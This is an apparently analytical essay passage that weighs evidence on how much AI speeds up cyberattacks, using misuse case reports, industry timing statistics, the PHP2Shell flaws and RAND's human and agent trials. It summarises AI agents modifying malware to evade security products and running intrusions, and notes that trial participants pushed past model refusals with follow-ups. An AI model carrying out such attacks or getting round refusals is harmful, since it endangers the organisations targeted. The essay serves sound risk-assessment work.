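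Lateral movement is also too rare to explain the rise in risk. Even if all 54 accounts were from the second half of the year, they would make up about 13% of that half and raise its average score by only 1.4 points.

Anthropic also argues that AI is making up for missing skill. The least skilled users in the study used about 16 techniques on average and the most skilled about 20, a surprisingly small gap. But there is no corresponding figure for attackers without AI. The closest thing to a baseline is a remark by Guru and colleagues that 16 techniques might have indicated a mature, well-resourced operation five years ago. The number of techniques is also a weak guide to what someone can do. GTG-1002 received the maximum risk score of 100 with 30 techniques, while several low-risk accounts used more.

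### Speed, scale and depth

The September report covers misuse that Anthropic stopped between December 2025 and August 2026, from hacking and propaganda to weapons development. It judges uplift by speed, scale and depth, which are roughly how fast an operation goes, how many targets it covers, and how far the attacker can get with each one. This improves on Google DeepMind's "throughput uplift", which combines speed and volume.

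The report defines uplift as extra harm, but most of its evidence is about extra activity, which may not cause extra harm. Anthropic warns that an operation's autonomy and its harm are separate matters. In several of the most serious break-ins it describes, a person directed every step.

Anthropic also says that its cases "aren't typical misuse" and that it chose the most notable and novel ones. They show what some people managed to do with AI, but we can't infer anything about the usual attacker from an average across them. Martin (2026) points out in *Anthropic caught Russia-linked spies using Claude in hacking operations* that Anthropic's report gives no broader figures on how much misuse the company detects. David Agranovich, who works on adversarial security at Google, warned that companies will stop sharing even cases like these unless someone encourages or requires them to.

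The table sets out the evidence and the baseline in six of the cases.

| Case | What Anthropic observed | Baseline |
|---|---|---|
| GTG-20006, Russian-linked spies | Agents rebuilt malware when security products detected it | An older, slower cycle, with no times given |
| GTG-50014, data thieves | Stolen token to full control of a cloud system in about 3 hours | None measured |
| GTG-10007, Chinese-speaking hackers | Over a dozen possible new software flaws found in a month | A past shortage of exploits and skilled people |
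| GTG-50029, lone hacktivist | Internal access to at least 14 of 42 targets | "Teams of operators", of no stated size |
| Consultant in Mali | Surveillance system covering about 25 million SIM cards | An engineering workforce of no stated size |
| Bird flu researcher | Thousands of messages over several weeks | The known limits of the models used |

### Rebuilt malware and a three-hour break-in

The GTG-20006 case has the clearest argument about speed. Anthropic links the group to Midnight Blizzard, which Western intelligence agencies attribute to Russia's foreign intelligence service. Spies have traditionally used a hacking tool until defenders learned to detect it, then spent time and money reworking it. GTG-20006 had AI agents watch for detections and keep modifying the malware until security products no longer recognised it. In 2016, the server behind the Cerber ransomware also produced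 new files automatically, but it changed only some unused data in them. GTG-20006's agents had to find and change the parts that were getting the malware detected, which is closer to a programmer's job.

Anthropic concludes that, "at least in theory", such attackers can get past new detections faster than defenders can produce them. Checking this would require knowing how long each rebuild took and how long defenders took to respond, but Anthropic reports neither.

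Faster rebuilding also matters only if rebuilding was slowing the attackers down. Suppose the agents take 5 hours to do a job that used to take a programmer 5 days, a speed uplift of 24. If defenders need a month to detect each new version, the group would have had working malware most of the time even without the agents, and its victims would notice little difference. Midnight Blizzard was active long before chatbots, so its earlier rebuilding times would make a good baseline, but Anthropic does not provide them.

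Anthropic reported times for the GTG-50014 intrusions, which it suspects were carried out by affiliates of ShinyHunters, a criminal collective known for stealing companies' data and demanding payment. One intruder started with a single stolen developer token (a digital key to a company's systems) and had full control of the company's cloud environment in roughly three hours. Another breach took "only hours" from first access to bulk theft of data. In a third, the attackers extracted more than 2,100 sets of login tokens belonging to over 40 organisations in about 34 hours, and AI agents did nearly all the work.

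CyberScoop's *AI lets small actors run state-level hacking campaigns, Anthropic report finds* presents these cases as showing that AI shortens criminal timelines, but no one gives the longer timeline from before. The 34 hours work out to about 62 sets of tokens an hour, and an ordinary script can copy login records at that rate. Three hours to full control may well be fast, but CrowdStrike's 2025 average of 29 minutes for an attacker's first move to another machine suggests that many intrusions progress quickly. That move comes much earlier than full control, so the average can't serve as the baseline either. ShinyHunters' own thefts from before its affiliates used AI agents would be a better comparison.

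### Work that used to take a team

In many of the other cases, Anthropic judges that one person did work that would once have needed several. The consultant in Mali used Claude as the main engineering workforce for a national surveillance system, and the lone hacktivist built a search service for exposing political opponents' personal data. If one person does a job that would have taken five people the same length of time, the labour uplift is 5, but Anthropic doesn't say how many people each job would have needed.

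Uplift can be measured against what the same person would have done alone without AI, or against how the same work would otherwise have been done. For the hacktivist, these baselines probably differ a great deal, because someone with no money for a team would have built much less or nothing. Mali's intelligence service could perhaps have hired a company, so AI might have saved it money and time without changing how much surveillance it ended up with. That makes the hacktivist's case better evidence of extra harm, even though the Malian system covers far more people.

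The hacktivist's case is also some evidence of depth. The hacktivist used Claude to develop an attack on a previously undocumented flaw, and the attack worked against at least four websites. The FortiGate attacker could not do anything comparable, but the two may have differed in skill as much as in their use of AI.

In the GTG-10007 case too, one of the users might have found some software flaws without AI. According to Anthropic, the two Chinese undergraduates in the case were part of a larger group, and one had interned at a security company and was interviewing for a job in offensive hacking. CyberScoop's summary credits the search for new flaws to two Chinese undergraduates, which makes them sound like beginners. The monthly total also consists of "possible" findings, so some may not be real.

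One case seems to offer a before-and-after comparison, but it lacks the figures needed to calculate the labour uplift. In its overview of surveillance, Anthropic says that a Chinese unit collecting intelligence on religious groups once had many teams of analysts and now has a single office, which uses AI to produce thousands of investigations a month. The detailed case study doesn't give the old number of analysts or their monthly output, and describes Claude only as a stand-in for a team.

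A network of dating apps came close to having a comparison group. Its operator put AI personas and real people in the same feed, at a ratio of about three to one, without telling customers which were which. The AI personas sent about 2.36 million messages in two weeks. But comparing the revenue from each kind of profile would not isolate what the AI added, because the human workers also used AI to suggest replies and handled the video calls that the personas could not.

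### More output without more harm

Propaganda shows most clearly that output can rise without a matching rise in harm. A French advertising agency used Claude to fill about 70 fake news sites with at least 8,913 articles in some 20 languages. If the agency would have produced 900 articles without AI, the uplift in volume is about tenfold. But most of the articles Anthropic identified drew little visible response from real readers. The campaigns that reached the most people went out through state broadcasters, which already had audiences.

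Something similar happened in Yemen, where a group used Claude Code in place of human software engineers to write guidance software for weapons. The work got far enough for the group to test-fire a rocket. The test appears to have failed, since the group came back to Claude within hours to ask what had gone wrong. Anthropic has no evidence that the group fielded a working weapon. AI seems to have helped with the programming, but Anthropic saw little of the rest of the project, so it is hard to say how much closer the group came to a usable weapon.

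Anthropic's best-supported judgment is that Claude gave only limited, "primarily clerical" help to a researcher outside the United States who spent weeks using it to plan and analyse work on a dangerous strain of bird flu. Anthropic's filters had confined the work to two of its weaker models, and earlier tests had shown that these could not do expert-level biology. The tests put a rough ceiling on what the models could have added, though they don't show what the researcher could have done without AI. In another biology case, a user drafted an entire grant application in about an hour with the much stronger Opus 5. Anthropic doesn't say how long the application would have taken without AI, or whether any research came of it.

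## Time from disclosure to exploitation: speed across the whole industry

None of the incidents so far came with a reliable baseline, and industry averages don't clearly provide one. Security companies publish yearly figures on how fast attackers work, some going back to before ChatGPT, and most show attackers getting much faster in 2025. But the figures cover all attackers, whether or not they used AI, and the average time can fall without anyone working faster if the mix of cases changes. The best-known claim, that AI cut the time to steal data from five hours to 72 minutes, rests on a statistic that doesn't measure AI use. A related fear is that attackers with AI will exploit flaws before they are fixed. That mostly didn't happen in October 2026 with two flaws in PHP, the language behind most websites, though emergency defences probably helped.

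### How the industry measures speed

Time to exploit is the number of days from a software flaw's disclosure, or the release of its fix, to the first known attack that uses the flaw. The number is negative if the attack came first, and the flaw is then called a zero-day. The usual source is M-Trends, the yearly report from Mandiant, a Google-owned security consultancy. Help Net Security's *Attackers are handing off access in 22 seconds, Mandiant finds* gives an average of 63 days for 2018, and PT Security's *M‑Trends 2026 report* (2026) gives minus 7 days for 2025. According to Google Cloud, the report's metrics come from Mandiant's investigations of targeted attacks, so they describe organisations that called in a consultant.

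Breakout time, the interval that Hutchins cited, averaged 29 minutes for criminals in 2025, and the fastest case took 27 seconds (CrowdStrike, 2026). The average was 98 minutes in 2021 and 48 minutes in 2024, according to Kiteworks' *CrowdStrike Drops Its 2026 Global Threat Report*.

Unit 42 measures the time from entry to data theft. Its 2026 report covers more than 750 major incidents between October 2024 and September 2025, according to the company's announcement, reprinted by KBI.Media as *Palo Alto Networks Unit 42 Releases Global Incident Response Report 2026*.

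The security company Rapid7 tracks how long after disclosure a flaw enters the US government's catalogue of flaws that attackers are known to use. The mean fell from 61 days to 28.5, and the median fell from 8.5 days to 5. The mean is much higher because some flaws enter the catalogue very late. This measure includes the time officials take to learn of an attack and list the flaw, so it can fall because officials got faster.

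| Interval | Source | Earlier figure | 2025 figure |
|---|---|---|---|
| Disclosure to first known exploitation (mean) | Mandiant | 63 days in 2018 | −7 days |
| Entry to spread inside the network (mean, criminals only) | CrowdStrike | 98 minutes in 2021, 48 in 2024 | 29 minutes |
| Entry to data theft (fastest quarter of cases) | Unit 42 | 285 minutes a year earlier | 72 minutes |
| Time to enter the US catalogue (median) | Rapid7 | 8.5 days | 5 days |

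### Where the 72 minutes came from

According to Unit 42's announcement, the fastest 25% of intrusions reached data theft in 72 minutes in 2025, down from 285 minutes the year before. The "five hours" in later versions is 285 minutes rounded up.

Later reports dropped the restriction to the fastest quarter. Milburn (2026) reported that the time taken to steal data had fallen from five hours to about 72 minutes, and said that AI may have contributed. Salivio (2026), in *AI-fuelled cyber attacks now steal data in 72 minutes*, did mention that the figure was for the fastest intrusions, but the headline credits AI without any hedge. AlgeriaTech's *The 72-Minute Number, In Context* calls the acceleration "exponential, not linear", but two data points can't show which it is. Fir Risk's *E81* goes furthest and puts the two numbers in columns headed "Before AI" and "With AI". Both numbers are from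 years after ChatGPT's release, so the "Before AI" heading is wrong.

Unit 42's numbers compare one year's cases with the next year's, not attackers who used AI with attackers who didn't. Cases are in the fastest quarter because of their speed alone, whatever tools the attackers had. Dividing 285 by 72 therefore gives a fourfold change between two years' caseloads, not an AI uplift of 4. Unit 42 invited the uplift reading by introducing the numbers with the statement that AI is "rapidly compressing the attack lifecycle".

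A figure for the fastest quarter is also very sensitive to the mix of cases. Suppose every intrusion is either a quick data theft that takes 72 minutes or a slow one that takes 285. In the first year, 20 of 100 cases are quick, so the 25th fastest case is slow and the figure for the fastest quarter is 285 minutes. In the second year, 30 of 100 are quick, so the 25th fastest case is quick and the figure drops to 72 minutes, even though neither kind of theft got faster.

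Those ten extra quick cases could be due to attackers starting to use AI. But the statistic would be the same if criminals had stopped exploring the network before taking what they could reach, or if the sample included a few more clients of the kind that gets robbed quickly.

### How an average turns negative

An average time to exploit of minus 7 days sounds as if attackers now routinely beat the fix by a week. A few very early attacks are enough to produce it, as in this invented example:

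| Invented figures | First year | Second year |
|---|---|---|
| Flaws exploited 10 days after disclosure | 8 | 8 |
| Flaws exploited 90 days before disclosure | 0 | 2 |
| Mean time to exploit | 10 days | −10 days |
| Median time to exploit | 10 days | 10 days |

In the second year, the eight ordinary flaws contribute 80 days and the two early ones contribute minus 180, for a total of minus 100 days across ten flaws. Defenders still have the same amount of time as before to deal with the eight ordinary flaws.

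Early cases do seem to have become more common. CrowdStrike reports a 42% increase in zero-days that attackers used before disclosure. AI may be partly responsible, since it is good at finding flaws, but that would be uplift in finding flaws, not in turning published ones into attacks faster. The kind of target also matters. Google Cloud's *M-Trends 2026* describes espionage groups that target firewalls and other network devices, which usually lack the monitoring software found on ordinary computers. If such groups account for a larger share of cases and tend to use zero-days, the mean time to exploitation falls even if no group has become faster.

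Better detection has the same effect. The interval ends at the first *known* attack, so it gets shorter if an investigator finds an earlier one in old logs. If one flaw in a set of ten moves from 10 days after disclosure to 90 days before disclosure, the mean falls by 10 days. Rapid7 counts 146 serious new flaws that attackers exploited in 2025, up from 7 in 2022, and some of that growth may come from more people looking.

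The interval also reflects only how quickly the first group exploits a flaw. Help Net Security describes a pair of 2025 flaws in Microsoft's SharePoint software that at least two groups exploited before the fix and three more exploited after it. The three later groups don't affect the time to exploit, although their speed would be better evidence about ordinary attackers.

Specialisation among criminals can shorten the intervals inside a network. Some criminals only break in, then pass their access to a second group that steals data or encrypts files. SecurityWeek's *M-Trends 2026* reports that the time between the break-in and this hand-off has shrunk from hours to 22 seconds. Briefly's *M-Trends 2026* attributes this to closer collaboration between the groups, often with automated processes. Two gangs that have agreed terms in advance can use an ordinary script to hand over access at once.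 Specialisation also shortens the second gang's breakout time if it arrives with working passwords.

A change in the mix of cases can also raise a figure. Median dwell time, the number of days an attacker stays in a network before anyone notices, fell from 146 days in 2015 to 11 in 2024, then rose to 14 in 2025. HaystackID attributes the rise largely to a high number of cases involving espionage or North Koreans who had got jobs at Western companies under false identities. The median for these cases was 122 days. Nobody takes the rise as evidence that AI slowed attackers down, and we should be equally cautious about attributing the falling averages to AI.

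### Was the trend already there?

CrowdStrike's series is the most useful one here because it has one data point from before ChatGPT and two from after. Average breakout time fell from 98 minutes in 2021 to 48 in 2024, or about 21% a year, and then fell 40% to 29 minutes in 2025. If the earlier trend had continued, the 2025 average would have been about 38 minutes, so breakout was about 1.3 times as fast as the trend implied.

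That 1.3 is a poor estimate of uplift, but it is much smaller than the headlines suggest. It could be too low, because AI may already have been speeding up attackers in 2023 and 2024, so the trend itself could be partly an AI effect. Using 2024 alone as the baseline gives 48 / 29, or about 1.7. AlgeriaTech says that CrowdStrike measured breakout times in hours in 2019, so attackers had been getting faster for some time before capable chatbots existed.

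For AI to account for the whole fall from 48 minutes to 29, many attackers would have to have adopted it in that one year. If every breakout would still have taken 48 minutes without AI, and AI halved that time, 79% of intrusions must have newly used AI to bring the average down to 29. Even if AI made breakout instantaneous, the share would have to be 40%. Adam Meyers of CrowdStrike calls breakout time the "clearest signal" of how intrusions have changed and speaks of an AI arms race (Underhill, 2026, *Crowdstrike 2026 Global Threat Report*). The company also counted 89% more attacks by adversaries who use AI, but that increase doesn't establish their share of all attacks. If their share rose from 1% to about 2%, AI would explain almost none of the fall. Hutchins, who calls AI-automated attacks extremely rare, would presumably expect a share about that low.

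Mandiant's series is less help, since a figure for 2018 and one for 2025 don't show when the fall between them happened.

### PHP2Shell as a test

The PHP flaws of October 2026 looked like the case where AI-driven speed would finally cause mass harm. PHP runs on about 70% of websites, and the two critical flaws, together called PHP2Shell, let an outsider take control of a web server without logging in. According to Whittaker (2026), in *PHP had a rough week for security*, the security company Calif had developed working attacks with help from AI earlier in the year and reported them to the foundation that maintains PHP. Word leaked on 20 October, a day before the fixes came out. Whittaker admits expecting a wave of mass hacks.

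The time AI appeared to save in this discovery is not a reliable measure of uplift. Researchers found several worrying bugs in PHP in 2024 but could not exploit them, so nobody fixed them. Ferreira (2026), in *PHP vulnerability post-mortem reveals bug was known two years ago*, reports that a small team of maintainers had known of the problem. Two years passed without an exploit, and then a working one came within months of using AI. But there is no sign that anyone spent those two years trying, and Calif's researchers are skilled and might have managed it by hand.

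The time to exploit depends on whose records one uses. *PHP2Shell Exploitation Attempt Detected Four Days Before Disclosure* (Poireault, 2026) reports that Amazon detected an attempt on 17 October. *PHP2Shell in the wild* (OffSeq, 2026) describes a first suspicious request about 16 hours before the fix, on decoy servers that could record attempts but not be broken into. *Limited reports of PHP bug exploitation emerge* (Greig, 2026) reports that the first large set of confirmed break-ins came later still.

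| What counts as the first exploitation | Date | Interval from the fix on 21 October |
|---|---|---|
| An attempt that Amazon detected | 17 October | −4 days |
| A request to OffSeq's decoys | 20 October | about −16 hours |
| Break-ins to real firewalls | mostly 23–24 October | 2 to 3 days |

PHP2Shell would enter an industry average as minus 4 days if an analyst counted attempts, but as a positive number if the analyst counted successful break-ins. The negative figure would help support the claim that attackers are moving faster than fixes.

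Attempts were plentiful from the start. Constantin (2026), in *PHP2Shell ‘more complicated than expected to exploit’, BSI says*, reports that by 22 October Cloudflare, which filters traffic for many websites, had counted millions, but German, Dutch and Japanese officials had not seen one succeed. SC Media UK's *PHP2Shell exploitation confirmed, but mass attacks remain elusive* reports that by 26 October a laboratory in Delft had recorded more than 50,000 requests from over 600 addresses, and the pace was still rising. The 35 successes confirmed by then were all on decoys that a researcher had set up to be easy to exploit. Unit 42 had withdrawn its statement that an attack on a European government agency was connected to the flaws.

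Jake Knott of the security company watchTowr said that the whole industry had spent almost a week "throwing their token budgets at PHP2Shell" (their spending on AI models), and that reliable, indiscriminate exploitation still wasn't happening. This is fairly direct evidence about AI, because it means that many capable people with good models had tried. The job may still have been possible, since the head of another company, Trail of Bits, said that it had an unreleased attack that worked on standard set-ups.

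At the end of October, the Israeli company Dream disclosed a campaign by a suspected Chinese group. Greig reports that the group broke into 24 firewalls, while *PHP2Shell Attack Roots 25 Servers, Breaches U.S. Government-Affiliated Network* (The Hacker News, 2026) gives the number as 25 servers. The group had started with about 19,000 firewalls and narrowed them to 240 targets, so it broke into roughly one target in ten. Some of the victims were in a network affiliated with the US government. Another company, GreyNoise, had seen at least six successful attacks. *PHP2Shell Attacks Root Palo Alto Firewalls but Fail Against WordPress* (Arghire, 2026) puts the number of potentially affected systems at more than 22.6 million and reports no compromised site running WordPress, the website software.

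Jones (2026), in *Palo Alto Networks firewalls compromised in chained attacks using PHP2Shell*, calls the firewall campaign AI-enabled. Dream found Claude Code installed on the attackers' server, along with a hacking platform set up to use two Chinese models and nearly 40 scripts in a style typical of AI. So the group very probably used AI, and it had a custom attack working within two or three days of the fix. But the evidence doesn't show how much of that speed came from AI. Dream thought the group was well prepared and capable. Whittaker takes the attempts before 21 October as a sign that some skilled attackers had stolen the details or found the flaws independently, so the group may also have had a head start. Deniz (2026), in *php2shell*, reports that one researcher broke into a baited test server in about 19 hours, so two or three days may not be unusually fast for an expert.

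Whittaker says the mass hacks never came because the flaws were hard to exploit and the biggest web hosts had received the fixes before the public did. Another defence was to take websites down until the fix arrived, which Deniz says was the official advice. Deniz also describes securing more than 300 websites in 24 hours. Banks in Japan went offline, apparently as a precaution.

Because of these defences, the small number of victims is weak evidence of how much AI sped attackers up. Suppose AI cuts the time to build a working attack from 20 days to 5, an uplift of 4. If owners patch their servers evenly over 30 days, about 83% of servers will still be open to the attacker with AI on day 5, compared with 33% for the attacker without AI on day 20. If an emergency leads all owners to patch within 3 days, neither attacker will find an open server, so no incident would reveal the uplift even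 though it is still 4.

Many servers remained vulnerable, and at the end of October Whittaker was still warning that millions of websites and servers had no fix. On 23 November Arghire (2026), in *phpAfterShell Vulnerability Revives PHP2Shell's Attack Path*, reported a new flaw that made a similar attack possible again. In December Irei (2026), in *PHP2Shell postmortem*, asked whether the industry had overreacted. Answering that would require estimating how many servers attackers would have broken into if everyone had patched at the usual pace.

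## RAND's cyberattack studies: a randomised trial and a test of AI agents

Neither the incidents nor the industry averages had a reliable baseline. A randomised trial has one because some participants do the same tasks without AI. RAND ran such a trial for the UK AI Security Institute (AISI) from September 2025 to January 2026 and found little evidence that AI helped people carry out cyberattacks, even though VoidLink and GTG-1002 date from the same months. RAND later tested AI agents on the same challenges, and the agents solved each one in under an hour with almost no human help. The trial's results probably differ from the incidents largely because its participants asked chatbots for advice, while the attackers had agents do the work.

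### Small gains and wide uncertainty

DFRLab's *Hacking with AI* (2024) describes an early experiment of this kind, held in June 2023. People with varying amounts of hacking experience played cyber war games with the help of either ChatGPT or search engines and other online resources. RAND's trial came more than two years later and used much stronger models.

RAND gave half of the trial's 157 participants access to AI models, which they used as chatbots. The models included OpenAI's o3 and GPT-5, Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 3.7 and Opus 4.1, and Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro. Participants had eight hours to work on challenges that formed three attack chains, each a series of questions that led through a complete attack. The chains covered network operations, attacks on operating systems, and finding and exploiting software flaws. Aguirre and colleagues report separate results for novices and for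 technical participants, some of whom had a background in cybersecurity.

| Effect of having AI | Novices | Technical participants |
|---|---|---|
| Completing the easiest chain | up 18 percentage points | up 5 percentage points |
| Completing the harder chains | almost nobody did, with or without AI | almost nobody did, with or without AI |
| Speed of those who completed a challenge | 2.2 times as fast | 1.4 times as fast |

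Most of the differences in completion were statistically insignificant, and so were the differences in speed. Chance alone could plausibly have produced them.

A trial of this size leaves a lot of uncertainty. Suppose, as an invented example, that 20 of 40 novices finish a chain with AI and 13 of 40 finish it without. The gap is 17.5 percentage points, but the 95% confidence interval runs from about −4 to 39 points, so AI could have slightly hindered novices or helped them a great deal. Even if AI really raised completion by 17.5 points, a trial with 40 people in each group would fail to reach statistical significance nearly two times in three. RAND's result therefore doesn't show that AI made no difference on the easiest chain.

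RAND suggests that the larger figures for novices may reflect "skill-levelling", in which AI helps weaker performers more than stronger ones. Some other studies have found this effect, but RAND's evidence for it is weak. The 13-point difference between the two tiers combines the errors in both estimates, so it is less certain than either.

Novices gained most on the first questions of each chain. Aguirre and colleagues call this "onboarding" uplift and think AI gave people some basic skills, the motivation to continue, or both. If the same happens outside the laboratory, AI might lead more people to attempt attacks without many more succeeding. This uplift would be hard to find in published incidents, which mostly involve attackers who made some progress.

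Refusals also held people back. Half of the participants with AI had a model refuse to answer at least once, and 40% of those (about 16 people, or one in five of everyone with AI) needed three or more follow-ups. Real attackers run into refusals too, which makes the trial more realistic, but experienced users may lose less time to them. Tang, Janis and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding Human-AI Collaboration in Cybersecurity Competitions*, analysed the chat logs of 38 people who used AI models during a 24-hour hacking contest. People with little experience using AI for security work accounted for 91% of the errors that came from safety restrictions.

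### Comparing only the people who finished

The ratios of 2.2 and 1.4 compare only the participants who finished. RAND decided at random who had AI, but if AI changes who finishes, the finishers with AI are no longer the same kind of people as the finishers without it. The comparison then loses the main advantage of random assignment, and a larger trial would not fix this.

Here is an invented trial with an eight-hour limit and ten people in each group. The groups have the same mix of ability.

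| Invented figures | Without AI | With AI |
|---|---|---|
| 2 strong participants | finish in 4 hours | finish in 2 hours |
| 3 average participants | would need 10 hours, so run out of time | finish in 7 hours |
| 5 weak participants | never finish | never finish |
| Average time of those who finish | 4 hours | 5 hours |
| Average over all ten, with 8 hours for anyone who doesn't finish | 7.2 hours | 6.5 hours |

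AI makes the strong participants twice as fast and enables the average ones to finish. But the finishers take longer on average with AI, because they now include three slower people. Comparing only finishers would therefore wrongly suggest that AI slows people down.

The ratio could also be too high if refusals or bad advice led slower participants with AI to give up, so that only the quickest finished. In RAND's trial, however, novices with AI completed the easiest chain more often, so the extra finishers were probably people who would otherwise have run out of time. The ratio of 2.2 is therefore more likely to be too low than too high, though chance could easily outweigh this effect in so small a sample.

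The average in the last row of the table avoids the problem by including everyone. *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) used this kind of average in an eight-week laboratory trial. The group with AI succeeded at one of the tasks, growing cells, about six days earlier. The difference was statistically significant, but it isn't a clean measure of speed on that task, because participants worked on several tasks at once and could choose which to do first.

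### The same challenges with agents

RAND published its follow-up in June 2026, four weeks after the trial. Sperisen and colleagues gave the trial's challenges to Claude Code, running the Sonnet and Opus 4.6 models, to see what AI could do as of April 2026. It solved all of them for less than $20 in total. The prompts contained no meaningful knowledge of cybersecurity, and a person stepped in only when processes stopped responding.

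The trial and the agent test used the same challenges, so the trial provides the human baseline that most tests of agents lack. On the harder chains, almost nobody without AI finished in eight hours, while the agent took less than one hour. The speed uplift is more than 8 for someone who would have needed longer than eight hours, and infinite for someone who could never have finished, as it was for the beginner who could not write malware without AI.

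Sperisen and colleagues conclude that anyone who can install Claude Code can now carry out attacks that non-experts could not in 2025. The result makes this likely, but they did not test it with novices. The agent was run by researchers who knew that each challenge had a solution and what a solution looked like. A novice might give up when a process hangs, or might not notice that the agent has gone wrong. These seem like much smaller obstacles than learning to carry out the attack.

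One model saved time and money by using progress that a different model had already made on the same target. RAND treats this as a warning that agents could exploit systems whose owners have not fully cleaned up after an earlier attack. Any run that began with part of the work already done would also overstate the agent's speed.

Nobody was defending the targets, and RAND says future tests need defenders who can detect an attack and respond. The follow-up also leaves out AI's effect on defence. Defenders can matter a great deal, since their quick response probably helped prevent mass break-ins through the PHP2Shell flaws.

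### What an agent test measures

*Toward a Threat Actor Profiling Taxonomy for Pre-Release Risk Management* (2026) points out that an uplift trial measures how a person and an AI perform together. RAND's follow-up leaves out most of what the person contributes. Someone has to decide to attack, choose a victim, notice false results and turn access into money or intelligence. GTG-1002's operators still did some of this themselves.

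A test of an agent alone is a better guide to the length of a whole attack when people do little of the work, as seems to have been the case with GTG-1002. Suppose an attack takes ten hours, split evenly between a person's work and an AI's. A model that does its part twice as fast saves 2.5 hours. If the person's part takes only one of the ten hours, the same improvement saves 4.5 hours.

Tang and colleagues' contest shows how much human involvement can limit an AI's performance. Players could use Claude Sonnet 4.5, Opus 4.1 and Haiku 3.5 through a chat assistant, and the researchers ran agents with the same three models on the same 17 challenges. The best agent, which used Sonnet 4.5, solved 12 challenges in about four hours and cost about $95 to run. Its score would have placed it second among the human teams.

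The players often added little to what the assistant suggested. They typically ran its commands at once and sent back the output, with a median gap of 23 seconds, and rejected fewer than 1% of the commands. An agent runs commands and reads the output itself, without waiting for a person. The players' skill in using the assistant also varied greatly. Those with a lot of AI experience succeeded in 62% of the tasks they brought to it, compared with 27% for those with little. A chatbot trial partly measures this skill, so its result depends on who takes part.

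People could still help the best agent. When its developers later gave it occasional hints on the five challenges it had failed, it solved two of them, which would have been enough for first place. One hint stopped the agent from repeatedly trying to fix a program that could not run on its machine. A test without people may therefore understate what a skilled attacker can do with an agent, even if it fairly reflects what a novice who leaves everything to the AI can do.

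An agent's results also depend on how much computing it may use. AISI's *Measuring AI Agents' Progress on Multi-Step Cyber Attack Scenarios* compares seven models, released between August 2024 and February 2026, on simulated attacks against a company network (32 steps) and an industrial control system (7 steps). Each doubling of the computing budget added about the same amount of progress, and progress had not levelled off at the largest budgets. A state-backed group could presumably spend far more on a single target than evaluators spend on a test run, and get further.

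Most tests also tell the agent that there is something to find, whereas an attacker facing an unfamiliar network has no guarantee that there is any way in. *Testing AI Agents on Web Security Challenges*, by the security companies Wiz Research and Irregular, describes ten challenges based on flaws in real company systems. The agents, which used Claude Sonnet 4.5, GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro, solved nine of them, according to SC Media's *AI agents solve 9 of 10 web security CTF challenges*. Wiz Research and Irregular caution that the agents showed this proficiency in directed tasks, and that a more realistic set-up with less direction affected their performance.

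AISI has since tested agents on Zero Energy, a simulated company network that it had hardened and in which it had not planted a route for attackers. Zorz (2026), in *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range*, reports that two OpenAI models broke in on their own. Kovacs (2026), in *UK's Hardest AI Hacking Test Doesn't Survive Its First Round*, identifies them as GPT-6 and GPT-6.2 Astra and calls the network the most difficult AISI had built. Planted weaknesses are therefore no longer a good reason to dismiss agents' successes in tests.

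### Why the incidents looked so different

The incidents and the trial contradict each other less than they first seem to. VoidLink has no reliable baseline, and its most defensible ratios, between 2 and 4, are not far from the 2.2 that RAND found for novices. GTG-1002 broke into only a handful of about 30 targets. The work also differed, since VoidLink's developer was writing software and RAND's participants were trying to break into systems. Still, GTG-1002 got AI to do most of the work in real intrusions, while RAND's participants almost never finished a harder chain with AI.

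One explanation is that the attackers were more skilled. GTG-1002 was a state-sponsored group with the expertise to build its own framework, which turned Claude Code into what IAPS calls a semi-autonomous offensive agent. Another hacking contest, NeuroGrid, held in November 2025 in the middle of RAND's trial, suggests that skill mattered at the time. IT Brief New Zealand's *Agentic AI boosts elite cyber teams but hinders rookies* (2026) reports that 120 teams used AI agents and 958 did not, and that experienced teams gained a lot from the agents while less skilled ones had weaker results.

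The best AI-assisted teams at NeuroGrid worked three to four times as fast as human-only teams, according to Help Net Security's *The best human hacking team still out-solved the best AI team*. That is well above RAND's 1.4 for technical participants, but NeuroGrid did not randomly assign teams to use AI. Across the whole field, AI-assisted teams solved challenges at 3.2 times the rate of the others, but the ratio was 1.69 among the top 5%. Weaker teams may have benefited more from AI, which would contradict IT Brief's account. The difference could also arise because casual entrants, who solve very little, were less likely to set up an agent.

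By April 2026, Claude Code could solve RAND's challenges from simple prompts that contained no expertise. Human skill may explain part of what GTG-1002 achieved in 2025, but it no longer seems necessary for challenges like RAND's.

The difference between agents and chatbots is a better explanation, but the follow-up alone can't establish it, because RAND replaced the chatbot with an agent and also replaced the 2025 models with newer ones. Tang and colleagues ran Opus 4.1, one of the models in RAND's trial, as an agent, so their results help separate the effects of the two changes.

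| | Chatbot with a human user | Agent |
|---|---|---|
| 2025 models | Almost nobody finished RAND's harder chains | Opus 4.1 solved 8 and 10 of 17 contest challenges in the two best agent programs |
| 2026 models | Not tested in these studies | Claude Code solved all of RAND's challenges |

The contest challenges were not the same as RAND's, so this is only a rough comparison. It suggests that a model from the trial could achieve much more as an agent than RAND's participants achieved with it. The results also depended on the agent program. Opus 4.1 solved only two challenges in one program and four in another, both of which were more restrictive.

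Newer models must also account for some of the improvement. In Tang and colleagues' contest, the best agent's score fell from 4,900 points to 1,100 when it ran the weaker Haiku 3.5. Help Net Security's *AI cyber capability is speeding past earlier projections* reports that AISI cut its estimate of how long it takes for the length of cyber tasks models can complete to double, from eight months in November 2025 to 4.7 months in February 2026. RAND's follow-up used models about six months newer than the trial's newest. At those rates, the newer models could handle tasks about 1.7 to 2.4 times as long, which could turn a near miss into a success.

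But newer models can't explain GTG-1002, because Anthropic detected that campaign in mid-September 2025, just as RAND's trial was starting. The attackers must have used models of about the same generation as the trial's participants. Unlike the participants, they ran several copies of Claude as agents.

One piece of evidence against this explanation is that Anthropic's risk scores were no higher for banned accounts that used coding agents than for those that used only chat, though these scores are a poor measure of uplift. Anthropic also expects scaffolding (the software that attackers build around a model) to become what distinguishes the most dangerous users. GTG-1002's framework was an example of such scaffolding.

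Time and motive probably matter as well. RAND's participants had eight hours, while an attacker can work for weeks and may be after money or state secrets. A time limit can also hide uplift completely. If AI cut the time someone needed from 40 hours to 10, they would be four times as fast but would still fail an eight-hour trial either way. This may have happened on the harder chains, where almost everyone failed. The follow-up shows that agents don't need the extra time, but not what a determined person with a chatbot could have done in a month.

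Low statistical power can explain why an 18-point gain on the easiest chain might not count as significant, but it is a poor explanation for the results on the harder chains. If AI had enabled, say, a third of the participants to finish those, about 26 people would have succeeded, and RAND would almost certainly have noticed.

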